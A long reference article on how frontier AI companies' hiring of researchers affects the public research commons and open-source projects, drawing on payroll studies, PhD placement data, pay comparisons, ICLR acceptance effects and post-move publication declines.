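# Talent concentration in frontier AI companies and its effects on public research and open source

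## What public AI research depends on and how people leave it

Talent concentration in artificial intelligence occurs when a few employers hire many of the field's skilled people, especially the most productive. These employers are the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many of the researchers and engineers they hire come from universities, nonprofits and volunteer software projects, where anyone could read or use their work. Critics argue that this hiring weakens public research and open-source software. Defenders usually reply that the companies publish a good deal and give away tools that universities would have struggled to build, and that their hiring opens positions for younger people.

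### The research commons

The AI research commons is everything in the field that anyone may use and build on. Its six parts are papers, code, data, model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which determine how it behaves), trained people, and independent expert judgement. Judgement is independent when someone with the right knowledge can assess an AI system without answering to the company that built it. In December 2020 Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, take the case as a sign that company labs may discourage research that conflicts with their commercial interests. An expert employed by such a lab has the knowledge to assess its systems but not the independence.

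Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, point out that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others, whereas the grass one cow eats is gone for the next. Overuse, the standard worry about a commons such as a shared pasture, is therefore little threat to a paper or a file of model weights. Hess and Ostrom describe another danger, underprovision, in which too little of the resource reaches the public. They add that the facilities that store and distribute information deteriorate unless somebody pays for their upkeep. So the research commons shrinks only when too few people keep adding to it and looking after it.

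The economist Paul Romer's distinction between designs and skills divides the six parts into two groups. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1989) explains that any number of people can use a design at once, while a skill belongs to one person, who cannot be in two places. Copying a design costs almost nothing, but training a second person costs as much as training the first. Papers, code, data and weights behave like designs, while trained people and their judgement behave like skills. A company that hires a researcher therefore leaves their published work available to others and buys their future working hours, which are the part of the commons that one employer can have only if another goes without.

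Code fits Romer's idea of a design imperfectly, since a program depends on other programs that keep changing. In *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), an AI engineer recalls a deep learning annotation tool that no one maintained after its developer graduated. Anyone could still copy the code, but eventually it would install only with a list of old package versions that the engineer happened to have saved on a personal computer.

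### Capability and attention

Looking after the commons takes capability, the skill to do the work, and attention, the hours that skilled people spend reviewing, supervising and maintaining. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) combines them as "reviewer capacity", the time and expertise available to assess contributions. Separating them is useful because a project can lose attention while keeping its capability.

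The curl project, which makes a tool for transferring data over the internet, used to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Its maintainers (the people who review changes, fix faults and decide direction) shut down the programme in January 2026 because, according to Baltes and colleagues, plausible but unfounded AI-generated reports were taking up too much of the reviewers' time. By October, according to the maintainer Daniel Stenberg, the invented flaws had largely disappeared, but accurate AI-assisted reports kept arriving in high volume, many of them hundreds of lines long. The maintainers were as skilled as before, but the demand on their time had grown. The case also suggests that AI tools will not simply fill the gap that departing people leave, since, as Baltes and colleagues argue, total review time rises with the number of contributions for as long as a human has to check any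 part of them.

Nadia Eghbal, who has studied open-source projects for years, observes in Chokshi and Eghbal (2022), *Learning from Open Source Communities*, that an open licence sets out how people may use code but very little about who makes it. Someone has to maintain the code, and that person's attention is limited. Danco (2020), in *Making is Show Business now*, calls this an upside-down tragedy of the commons, because users can consume the code without limit while its creators become overextended.

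Many popular open-source projects depend on a single developer. Software researchers measure this dependence with the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) computed it for 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, the main host for open-source code, and found a truck factor of one in 57% of them. In 315 projects (16%), every core developer had left at some point. New core developers rescued 128 of those (41%), usually through the work of one person. The rescuers had the skill to take over, but when Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 of them, the main obstacles they reported were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code.

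Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the exercise on 36,464 projects, most of them much smaller, and the result looks far worse. Almost 90% had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27% of those had attracted a new core developer. Part of the difference comes from the choice of projects, and part probably from how each study defines a departure. Avelino and colleagues count a developer as gone only if the project has newer changes at least a year after that developer's last one, so they can miss a project where all work has stopped. Nourry and colleagues count anyone inactive for a year, which includes people who had simply finished writing a small program.

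Neither team recorded why people left, so neither figure measures the effect of company hiring. Code records alone may never be enough to measure it. In *Beyond the Grave*, Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) examined 750 scientific software projects that had gone quiet and then become active again. For just over half, they could not tell from the project's public record why it had gone quiet. The most common outcome, at 31.6%, was a recovery followed by another decline.

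Capability and attention are separate, but over time capability depends on attention. Students learn research from supervisors who read their drafts, and newcomers to a software project learn it from maintainers who explain why a change isn't acceptable. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) defines a project's sustainability as its ability to keep generating the labour that maintains it, which includes turning newcomers into core developers. A department or project that loses this attention can rely for some years on the capability it has already built up, but after that it has fewer people to draw on.

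### The routes out

The least visible way to leave public research is to take a first job in industry after graduating, because no post falls vacant and no project loses a maintainer. Public research still loses the teaching and open work that the graduate, trained with public money, would have done. Statistics can also miss these moves. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) uses payroll records to trace American AI researchers, and counts a move to industry when someone who had worked at a university for the previous three quarters now works elsewhere. Some doctoral students live on stipends that don't appear in those records, so their moves may not be counted.

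Professors can leave a university entirely, temporarily or in part. When a professor resigns, the university loses both their skill and their time. A professor on leave has the right to return, but the university must find someone to supervise their students in the meantime. A professor with a joint appointment works for a company while keeping a university post, so they remain on the department's staff list but give it fewer hours. Counts of departures will therefore understate the loss of professors' time wherever joint appointments are common.

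Sometimes a company hires a whole team. It may also buy a small firm, or license its technology, mainly to employ its people, which is called an acqui-hire. Either can do more damage than the same number of scattered departures, because the colleagues who could have trained replacements leave too. A company can also buy the firm that employs an open-source project's maintainers. The existing code keeps its licence, but the new owner decides how the maintainers spend their working hours.

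Geoffrey Hinton's move to Google in 2013 combined several of these routes. Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, had worked with two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, on AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current era of AI. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two graphics cards (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). The three incorporated a company, DNNresearch, in 2012, and Google announced in March 2013 that it had bought the company (*Google buys machine learning startup*, 2013). VatorNews (2013) thought Google had probably bought the firm to hire its staff, since the firm was a year old and seemed to have no products. Google did not disclose the price, but The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) reports that it was $44 million.

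Both students went to Google, while Hinton stayed at the university part-time. According to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, he would divide his time between his own research and the company, working at Google's Toronto office and spending several months a year in California. The deal would also support the graduate students who remained in his group, to which Google had recently given $600,000. Toronto thus lost two early-career researchers and part of Hinton's time, and received some funding in return.

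The AlexNet paper remained public. It has more than 172,000 citations, and other people rebuilt the program from it. The original code, however, belonged to Google. Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum, asked Krizhevsky in 2020 about releasing it, and the museum could publish it only in March 2025, after five years of negotiation. The delay probably did little harm to researchers, who already had the paper and the rebuilt versions. The larger unknown is what Krizhevsky and Sutskever would have published, and whom they would have taught, as professors.

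### The argument in four premises

Worry about the overall pattern is now common among researchers. At Open Frontier, a meeting in San Francisco at the end of June 2026, the talk centred on talent, compute (the specialised chips and computing time that AI needs) and data pooling in a few closed labs, as Heath (2026), in *The AI frontier is closing*, reported. Jurowetzki and colleagues had made much of the case five years earlier. They warned that industry demand could shrink the pool of people available for public-interest research and leave public authorities less able to regulate AI. Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

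1. Talent is concentrating in a few companies.
2. People who move add less to the commons than they would have added had they stayed.
3. The loss spreads to the students, colleagues and projects they leave, and newcomers do not replace it.
4. What the companies release does not make up for it.

Akcigit and colleagues find that industry employed 68% of AI researchers in the United States by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Universities could, however, lose share in a growing field and still employ more AI researchers than before. The public would lose as many papers if the same people were spread across five hundred secretive firms as it would if they worked for a few. Concentration matters because, with few employers, a handful of publication policies determine what research is published, and experts with no tie to any of those employers become hard to find.

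The claim about movers depends on what they would have done had they stayed, which nobody can observe. Researchers approximate it by pairing each mover with a similar person who stayed. The pairing can be wrong if companies pick people who were about to become more productive, or less. Better matching won't answer another objection. Some experiments need more compute than any university has, so a person who wants to run them would have produced different public work by staying, or none.

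Whether the loss spreads depends on how quickly other people step in. They have rescued some software projects, but more have gone unrescued, so rescue can't be relied on.

Company releases are a serious objection to the premise that concentrating talent in companies harms public research and open source. Jurowetzki and colleagues note that the first software frameworks for deep learning, Theano and Caffe, came from universities, and that Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch later overtook them. They also explain how companies benefit from giving such work away. Publishing attracts researchers who care about academic esteem. Free tools can become the standard on which the company sells other services, and they train future employees at no cost to the firm. These are good reasons to expect releases to continue, but a company that finds secrecy more profitable than esteem or standard-setting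 has a strong incentive to stop.

### Adding it up

The premises fit into one line of bookkeeping, which is this reference's own simplification and does not come from the literature:

*net change in the commons = company releases + newcomers' work − movers' lost output − losses among those left behind*

The effect of departures should be measured against what public AI research and open source would have been if the researchers who left for companies had stayed. The work of a young researcher who fills a vacated post therefore counts as newcomers' work only if the university would not have hired that person anyway. Likewise, a model released by a company counts only if the company would not have released it without its new recruits.

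The main risk is double counting. If a professor would have published ten papers at a university but publishes four from a company instead, the net loss is six. This can be recorded as a loss of ten and a company release of four, or as a loss of six and no release. Recording a loss of six and a release of four counts the company papers twice and gives a net loss of two, a third of the real figure.

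Gains and losses also have to be counted separately for each part of the commons, because model weights and hours of supervision can't be measured in the same unit. A company might release enough models to give the public a net gain in weights, while the number of people free to examine those models falls. A combined total would hide that shortage. The effects also appear at different times. When a researcher leaves public research, the loss of their papers is visible within a year or two. The loss of the students they would have supervised becomes visible several years later, when those students would have graduated, and the newcomers who might replace them need about as long to train.

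## How concentrated AI talent is and why researchers move

There is good evidence, up to about 2020, that AI researchers have shifted from universities to industry as a whole. The claim that a handful of companies employ many of the best of them is harder to check, because the main datasets end before OpenAI and Anthropic became large employers.

### The shift to industry

Akcigit and colleagues linked published papers to job records at the US Census Bureau. Because many people can share a name, the team searched for people with each author's name living near the institution listed on the paper, then checked which of them had been on its payroll within two years of publication. They matched 63% of the author entries this way, which gave them 42,000 AI researchers whose jobs and pay they could follow from 2001 to 2021. A big advantage over counting papers is that payroll records still include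 researchers who join a company and stop publishing.

The rise in industry's share of AI researchers, from 48% to 68%, rests on broad definitions of both "industry" and "AI researcher". "Industry" means every employer outside colleges, universities and similar schools, including hospitals and independent nonprofits. A researcher who left the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that builds open models, for a company would be counted in industry both before and after the move. "AI researcher" means anyone who has published and whose most frequent field is AI or a related field such as computer vision. This includes someone who wrote one AI paper as a student and now builds ordinary business software. So 68% is the share of people with AI research training who work outside universities, and the share of active researchers could be quite different.

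The number of AI researchers at universities probably grew, but far more slowly than in industry. Akcigit and colleagues counted about 7,500 AI researchers in industry in 2001–2010 and about 18,000 in 2011–2021. Even if industry's share had been 48% throughout the first period and 68% throughout the second, which exaggerates the shift, universities would have had about 8,100 and then 8,500.

The share of academic AI researchers who move to industry each year has also risen, from 2.2% at the start of the 2010s boom to 3.4% by the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. These records count doctoral students and adjunct teachers as academics, so a new PhD starting a first job in industry counts the same as a tenured professor leaving for Google. The rates also leave out people who moved from companies to universities, so they measure gross departures,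 while a brain drain means a lasting net outflow.

### Where new PhDs go

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tracks 150,000 people who had published at any of 89 computer science conferences, using job histories posted on a professional networking site. Three years after finishing a PhD, 61% of 2005 graduates were working in academia, compared with 47% of 2020 graduates. The share in tenure-track posts, the usual route to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%, while the share at six large technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%. The shift was slightly sharper among graduates of the top 50 departments, so universities weren't simply keeping the strongest people and letting others go.

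More recent figures look better for universities. The annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses a survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada to track where new AI PhDs go. In 2022, industry hired 280 of the 362 who took jobs in industry, academia or government, or 77%. In 2024 it hired 288 of 442, or 65%. (The report also gives 62.75% for 2024, but that is a share of a larger group that includes graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other position.) Over the same period, the number going to academia rose from 79 to 145. The chapter's online summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, describes industry's share as flat, but the share fell while the number of graduates industry hired stayed nearly the same.

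Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of a brain drain. It does count against a simple version in which industry takes a larger slice every year. But the sources differ so much in whom they count that they hardly contradict each other:

| Source | People counted | Period | Share in industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akcigit and colleagues | US authors whose main field is AI, at any career stage | 2001 to 2019 | 48% to 68% |
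| Miserocchi and colleagues | PhDs with computer science conference papers, in many countries, three years after graduating | Graduates of 2005 to graduates of 2020 | 39% to 53% |
| Stanford HAI | New AI PhDs in the US and Canada, on graduating | 2022 to 2024 | 77% to 65% |

Akcigit and colleagues measure industry's share of everyone in the field, while Stanford HAI measures its share of one year's entrants. If the definitions matched, sending 65% of entrants to industry would keep industry's overall share near its current 68%. The recent fall in the share of entrants going to industry could therefore stop industry's overall share from growing without restoring much of what universities lost. The fall also began from a peak in 2022, and by Stanford HAI's counts, the 65% share in 2024 was the same as in 2017.

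The timing of the count also matters because many PhDs first take a temporary postdoctoral post. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore look at the third year after graduation. Some of the 145 who went to academia in 2024 will probably be in industry by 2027. A survey of graduates misses students who leave for a company before finishing. Supervisors have begun to plan for such departures. The Information, a technology news site, describes Naomi Saphra, an incoming professor at Boston University, considering how likely applicants are to stay with the programme rather than leave quickly for a corporate job.

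It is also unclear why academia's intake grew. Universities may have become more attractive, or companies may have become choosier about new graduates while paying more for established researchers. The table would look the same in either case. The survey group of 442 is also a small share of the people AI companies might hire. The same chapter counts about 6,000 doctorates in 2024 in fields related to AI software in the United States alone, a wide category that includes applied mathematics.

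### How few companies

Employment within industry became more concentrated in the six large firms. Among 2005 PhD graduates who were in industry three years later, about one in eight worked at one of the six. For 2020 graduates, the share was about one in five, so about four in five still worked at other firms.

The list of six suits the 2010s better than the present. It includes IBM but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and the data end in 2023. A researcher who left Google for OpenAI in 2022 is therefore counted as leaving the top firms. Akcigit and colleagues, whose data end in 2021, have a similar problem. They sort companies into "incumbents", which are at least 20 years old and have at least 1,000 employees, and all others. After 2017 the yearly rate at which young academics left for incumbents rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other firms stayed at 2.6%. OpenAI (founded in 2015) and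 Anthropic (2021) are too young to be incumbents. Facebook is also too young, and Google only qualifies from 2018. The finding that talent flows to old, large firms is therefore not about the frontier AI companies, and it may understate how strongly those companies attract researchers.

Industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, but this often-cited figure doesn't measure how concentrated talent is. Training a record-setting model now costs more than almost any university can spend, so companies' share would rise with the price of compute even if no researcher changed jobs. Each model also counts once, whether ten people built it or a thousand. Industry's share varies widely with the kind of output counted. Its share of AI papers by American researchers rose only from 27% to 32% in the two decades that Akcigit and colleagues studied, while its share of AI patents rose from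 86% to 95%. Miserocchi and colleagues find that over 45% of AI conference papers have industry researchers as authors.

Fortune (August 2026) published figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent, on how many research and advanced-engineering staff AI companies hire for each one who leaves. In 2025 the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. At Google DeepMind it fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. All four were still gaining staff. But a young, fast-growing company will have a high ratio almost automatically, and a hire from a rival raises the ratio as much as a hire from a university.

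That last point applies to most moves that make headlines. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, left Google for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid over $2 billion to hire him and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Neither move took anyone out of a university, so they matter for concentration only because they change which company's publication policy applies to each researcher.

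Departures from start-ups suggest that the largest companies are drawing in talent. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Lilian Weng, who left Thinking Machines Lab in 2026, was the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up within a year. She was reportedly returning to OpenAI. Barret Zoph, another former leader of the start-up, had already returned to OpenAI but soon left again. If well-funded new firms can't keep their founders, the field is likely to stay concentrated even as individuals keep moving.

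### Professors leaving in 2026, and whether they come back

The claim that universities are now losing professors faster rests mostly on press reports, because the large datasets end in 2021 and 2023. Several of these reports repeat one another, so it helps to trace each one to its original source.

Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign joined Meta in July 2026, according to a list The Information published that month. The list also includes Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. Zhang (张) summarised the list for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. It was not clear whether Koyejo would continue teaching. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, said faculty departures had risen sharply in 2026.

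*Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), published in the Washington Post later that month, covers other disciplines. Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. Since May, Google and Anthropic had also hired three economists who study AI's effect on jobs: Chad Jones of Stanford, Alex Imas of Chicago and Anton Korinek of Virginia. All four were on leave from their universities. In September, Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, told Business Insider that she worried about losing faculty to AI companies. *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026) reports on the interview and names two professors who would be away that year, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones. The Post's article also names Jones,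 so adding up press reports would count him twice.

That makes eight named professors. The list is too short, and depends too much on which names reporters found interesting, to support an estimate of how many professors leave each year. It does suggest that recruitment has spread beyond computer science, since three of the eight are economists and one is a mathematician. Akcigit and colleagues' data cover authors who publish mainly in AI, and Miserocchi and colleagues' data cover computer science conferences, so people like these four would mostly be missing from both. Updating either study to 2026 would therefore still miss part of this recruitment.

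How much universities lose from these departures depends on how many researchers return. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of the AI researchers who left academia were still in industry within five years of leaving. The remaining 30% is not negligible, and those who return may bring back experience they could not have gained at a university. Gonzalez considers it ideal for scholars to learn in industry and then return to teach what they learned. He doubts that this cycle will continue, and expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there.

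Gonzalez's forecast and the 70% figure are compatible, though they concern different groups. The 70% figure covers young researchers in first jobs as well as professors, and it describes moves made when pay was lower and the gap in compute was smaller. Professors on leave still have a post to return to, which should make returning easier. But most of the leaves that began in 2026 have not ended yet, so the only evidence about them is what colleagues expect. Announced returns in 2027 and 2028 would be much better evidence.

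### Pay

Pay is the best-documented reason researchers move. In 2001, an AI researcher at the threshold of the top 1% of earners in industry made $595,000 a year, about twice the $301,000 earned by their counterpart in academia. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, a ratio of about five. Akcigit and colleagues adjusted all four amounts to 2015 dollars. Industry pay is probably understated, since payroll records include stock options only once exercised and leave out later gains on shares. The gap between industry and academia widened by 400% in AI, compared with 75% among scientists in general.

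Few people earn that much, so the average mover's pay gain matters more for explaining why thousands have moved. To estimate it, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left a university for industry with people of the same field and age who moved between universities in the same year. This comparison is sensible because people who change jobs usually get a raise wherever they go. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in an unaffected group from the change in a similar affected group. Those who went to industry ended up earning 63% more relative to those who stayed in academia, compared with 23% for scientists in general.

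The 63% gain applies only to people who accepted an offer. Those who stayed may have had smaller offers, or none, so it isn't an estimate of what a typical professor would gain by leaving. A large raise also doesn't establish that people left for the money. It does show that the financial cost of staying in public research is much higher in AI than in other sciences.

Some academics earn part of the industry pay premium without leaving their universities. The share of AI academics with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and income from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3% to 7.6% of AI researchers' total earnings. These figures are underestimates because the records omit consulting fees. Big corporate labs have let established academics keep part-time university posts. Some professors told Fortune (2025) that this is as common as ever, while others said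 that competition for talent has made it rarer.

Offers since 2021 have gone well beyond anything in the census data. Meta reportedly offered one researcher, the co-founder of a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers, $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). Even after inflation, that is more than twenty times the top-1% industry salary of 2021. The form of the pay matters too. In January 2026, Fortune reported that Google and Meta had offered researchers large stock packages that could sometimes be converted to cash within months, while OpenAI and Anthropic had talked about going public within a year or two. A university has no equivalent of shares that might multiply in value, and neither does a start-up that is years from a sale.

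Axios reports that some researchers also expect their skills to command a premium for only a limited time, because AI systems may eventually do more of the work of improving AI. Someone who believes this has a reason to join a company now even if they don't prefer its research, and might return to a university once they are financially secure. If these researchers are right, hiring in 2026 would be a poor guide to hiring in the 2030s.

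### Whom the companies recruit

Researchers' desire for pay or compute explains only part of the shift. Companies' choices also contribute, and Miserocchi and colleagues have unusually good evidence of this. They found that each AI conference paper a student published before graduating was associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of a job at one of the six large firms, an increase of about 7% over the average. Papers in other areas of computer science predicted academic jobs instead. But this correlation could arise simply because students who already want to work at Google write more AI papers.

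They separated the two explanations using data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three most prominent AI conferences. ICLR publishes every submission along with the referees' scores and the editor's decision. Referees score papers from 1 to 10, and ICLR accepts most papers that average above 6.5 and rejects most that average below 5. For papers in between, the outcome is close to luck and depends a good deal on which editor handles them. NeurIPS, another leading conference, tested this in 2014 by reviewing some papers twice, and the second review rejected 60% of those the first had accepted.

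Two people can write papers of about the same quality and have only one accepted. If companies hire the accepted author more often, the acceptance itself probably made the difference. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. A straight comparison would mislead because accepted authors differed from rejected ones in several ways. For example, they were slightly younger, and more of them had already worked at a top firm. The researchers therefore gave more weight to rejected authors who closely resembled accepted ones, so that the two groups matched on average in referee scores, age, education, publications and past jobs. They then compared how many in each group moved to the six firms, leaving out anyone who was already at one the year before.

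An acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six by 2.9 percentage points after one year and 6.7 after three. The three-year effect was 9.4 points for students and postdocs and about 2 for more senior academics. These are large effects for a single paper, given that only a few percent of rejected authors made such a move.

Weighting can balance only what the researchers recorded, and after weighting, accepted papers still had an average score 0.38 points higher. Editors also read the papers, and may notice promise that the scores miss and that a company would notice too. Some of the effect could therefore come from the authors' talent rather than the acceptance. However, many rejected papers eventually appear at another conference, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of publishing. The results held up when the team matched authors differently. Accepted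 authors were also no more likely than rejected ones to list a job on their profiles, so better-kept profiles don't explain the difference.

Companies also sponsor ICLR, paying between $5,000 and $100,000 and often holding recruiting events there. Google, Amazon and Facebook sponsored it every year from 2017 to 2025. For students and postdocs, having a paper accepted raised the chance of joining one of the smaller sponsors within a year by about one percentage point. It had no such effect for firms that sponsored only the year before or the year after, which suggests that meeting recruiters in person accounts for part of the increase.

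Among male students and postdocs, an ICLR acceptance led to jobs at the six firms and had no visible effect on getting a tenure-track post. Among women, it raised the share in tenure-track jobs by about 7 points one to two years later, with no lasting rise in jobs at the big firms. Akcigit and colleagues find a similar split over two decades, with women going from 16% to 29% of AI researchers in academia but only from 19% to 23% in industry. They also find that the median age of AI researchers in industry fell from 39 to 37, while in academia it stayed at 42.

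For public research, the ICLR results mainly imply that companies find people through their published work. Researchers who joined the six firms had been publishing in core AI areas at almost twice the rate of those who took tenure-track posts, but their output fell sharply after they joined. The firms therefore hire disproportionately from the people who were contributing most to public research.

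### Compute, access and influence

Researchers often give compute as their reason for moving. Gonzalez said that if he had industry's research resources, he would find it very hard to return to a university and work with graduate students who have very limited equipment. For Soule, the attractions include compute, data and the prospect of share sales. Data probably matters more than compute to the economists, because a company that runs a chatbot can see how people use AI at work in a way that no outside scholar can. Access to unreleased models is likely to attract people for the same reason. How much that access affects their decisions is a guess, because the evidence consists of individual accounts rather than surveys.

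Such accounts deserve some caution. Gonzalez and Soule stayed and are explaining why others left, and those who leave have a reason to mention compute before money, because it sounds better. But a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that the departures from Thinking Machines "have more to do with money than otherwise", and Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried about recruits who come for the pay rather than the mission.

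Statistics also can't easily separate pay from compute as motives for moving. Top pay in industry rose sharply after AlexNet in 2012, while moves to large incumbents increased after 2017, when the transformer made very large training runs worthwhile. Akcigit and colleagues note that big firms had the data, hardware and staff to exploit the transformer. But the companies with the most compute also pay best, so a researcher drawn by either would have moved to the same companies.

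Moves between companies are a partial test of why researchers move. Google and OpenAI both have enormous amounts of compute, so compute can't explain much of a move from one to the other. Money could, and so could the wish for more say over what gets built or for a particular technical approach, two motives that researchers mention to Axios. Such moves are frequent, which suggests that these other motives are strong among people who already have the hardware. Professors who join a company get more money and more compute at once, so their moves don't show which of the two mattered more. The most informative cases would be professors who were offered serious compute without having to leave, or a large salary without the compute.

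Some researchers who could join the AI companies choose not to. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that as the companies draw professors and students away, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what they build. For someone who shares this concern, independence is itself a reason to stay, and pay or computing power can't replace it. None of the datasets separate these people from the rest of the roughly 97% of academic AI researchers who did not leave in a given year.

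## What researchers publish after joining a company

Two large studies found that AI researchers' paper output fell by more than half within a few years of moving from universities to companies, compared with researchers who changed jobs but stayed in academia. The public's loss is harder to estimate, because companies release things other than papers and some of the researchers who moved to companies would have published less anyway.

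### Trading freedom for pay

Economists had a theory of this trade before the AI boom. In *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) model research as a chain of stages that ends in a marketable product. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which has a probability *p* of moving the work to the next stage, or an alternative that brings the product no closer. A share *α* of scientists would choose the practical approach anyway. The others would need an extra payment, *z*, to take it.

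A university lets scientists choose their approach, so it can pay the ordinary wage. They choose the practical approach with probability *α*, so the work advances with probability *αp*. A company directs everyone to the practical approach, which raises that probability to *p*, but a scientist who prefers another approach needs extra pay of *z* to follow it. The company hires people before anyone knows which approach they will prefer, so it has to offer all of them the average compensation, (1 − *α*)*z*, on top of the ordinary wage.

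If the next stage is worth *V*, directing the scientist adds (1 − *α*)*pV* in expected value and costs (1 − *α*)*z* in pay. Both the gain and the cost arise only when the scientist would have chosen something else, so the (1 − *α*) cancels and directing the scientist is worthwhile when *pV* is greater than *z*. Since *V* grows as the work approaches the market, universities have the advantage in early research and companies in later development. Companies may still take over too early, because a firm will enter as soon as a project is profitable, even if the project would be worth more with scientists free to choose.

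The model implies that researchers who move to a company earn more and have less choice of topic. It doesn't directly imply that they publish fewer papers, because it doesn't address who can read their results. They would publish fewer if the company steered them towards product work or kept their results private.

In the model, a university scientist can work on anything, but an academic who wants to study the largest AI systems may not have the equipment. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, was clear that she needed the data, compute and budget that frontier safety research requires, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Joining a company can give a researcher like her a wider choice of problems. Pay rises are also a poor guide to how much freedom researchers gave up, because AI companies bid against each other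 for the same people.

### Papers and patents after leaving academia

Akcigit and colleagues measured how researchers' output changed when they switched jobs between 2004 and 2018. They used an event study, following the same people year by year before and after the switch.

As in their pay estimate, the team compared people who left academia with people who moved between universities. People who change jobs may be more ambitious or unhappier than those who stay, and any move interrupts work for a while. Since both groups moved, a difference in their output is more likely to come from where they went.

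Two further choices affect the result. The team dropped the year before the move, because people looking for a job may already be neglecting their current one, and used the year before that as the baseline. They also included only leavers who worked at universities for the four years before the move and outside them for the four years starting with the move, and compared them with people who stayed in academia for all eight years.

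Before the move, the two groups had similar publication trends. In the year of the move, the number of papers leavers published fell by 25% relative to the comparison group. The gap reached 49% a year later, 59% after two years and 64% after three.

Leavers' chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points. Akcigit and colleagues call this a reduction of one-third, but 65% of leavers had published in the baseline year, so their chance fell by nearly half. Together, the two results suggest that almost half of the leavers who would have published in a given year publish nothing, and that the others publish about a third less.

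Patents, by contrast, rose by 530% after three years, a large percentage because leavers had started at only 0.06 patents per person per year. If the comparison group's output had stayed level, the average leaver would have gone from 2.1 papers a year to about 0.7, and from 0.06 patents to about 0.4, losing roughly four papers for each patent gained.

The estimated fall in papers is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 71%. The estimate for patents is imprecise, and the data are compatible with leavers producing anywhere from about two to about eighteen times as many patents as they otherwise would have.

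Comparing movers with other movers doesn't remove every difference between them. Someone who has lost interest in writing papers is more likely to take a company job, and would probably have written fewer papers at a university too. The similar paths before the move are reassuring but don't rule this out, because the loss of interest may have prompted the move. The four-year requirement also excludes people who soon went back to a university, so the 64% describes lasting moves, and the average loss across everyone who leaves is probably smaller.

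Output could fall this sharply for at least three reasons. The company may give researchers work that doesn't lead to papers, or it may keep their results secret. Third, Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue in a working paper that large firms sometimes hire and keep leading researchers mainly so that rivals can't have them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch 'Em All* reviews their paper sceptically. If firms usually hired researchers to keep them from rivals, patents should have fallen along with papers. The rise in patenting suggests that most researchers who leave for companies are kept working, though firms could still be hoarding a few stars, and a dominant firm might also file patents to block competitors.

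### Moves to the largest technology firms

Miserocchi and colleagues studied a narrower group, researchers whose first observed career move was to one of the six large technology firms. They compared them with researchers whose first move was to a tenure-track job, and followed about 30,000 people in total from five years before the move to five years after.

Five years after joining the six firms, researchers were publishing 57% less at computer science conferences than the comparison implies they would have otherwise. Their AI papers were down 46% and their papers in other areas of computer science were down 65%. The decline was steepest in the first two years, but the gap was still widening slowly in the fifth, so settling into a new job can't explain it.

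The 57% figure compares movers with researchers who took tenure-track jobs, who also published a little less at first but then recovered and resumed their growth. It therefore includes both the drop in the movers' own output and the growth they missed, which makes it the right measure of what the public lost.

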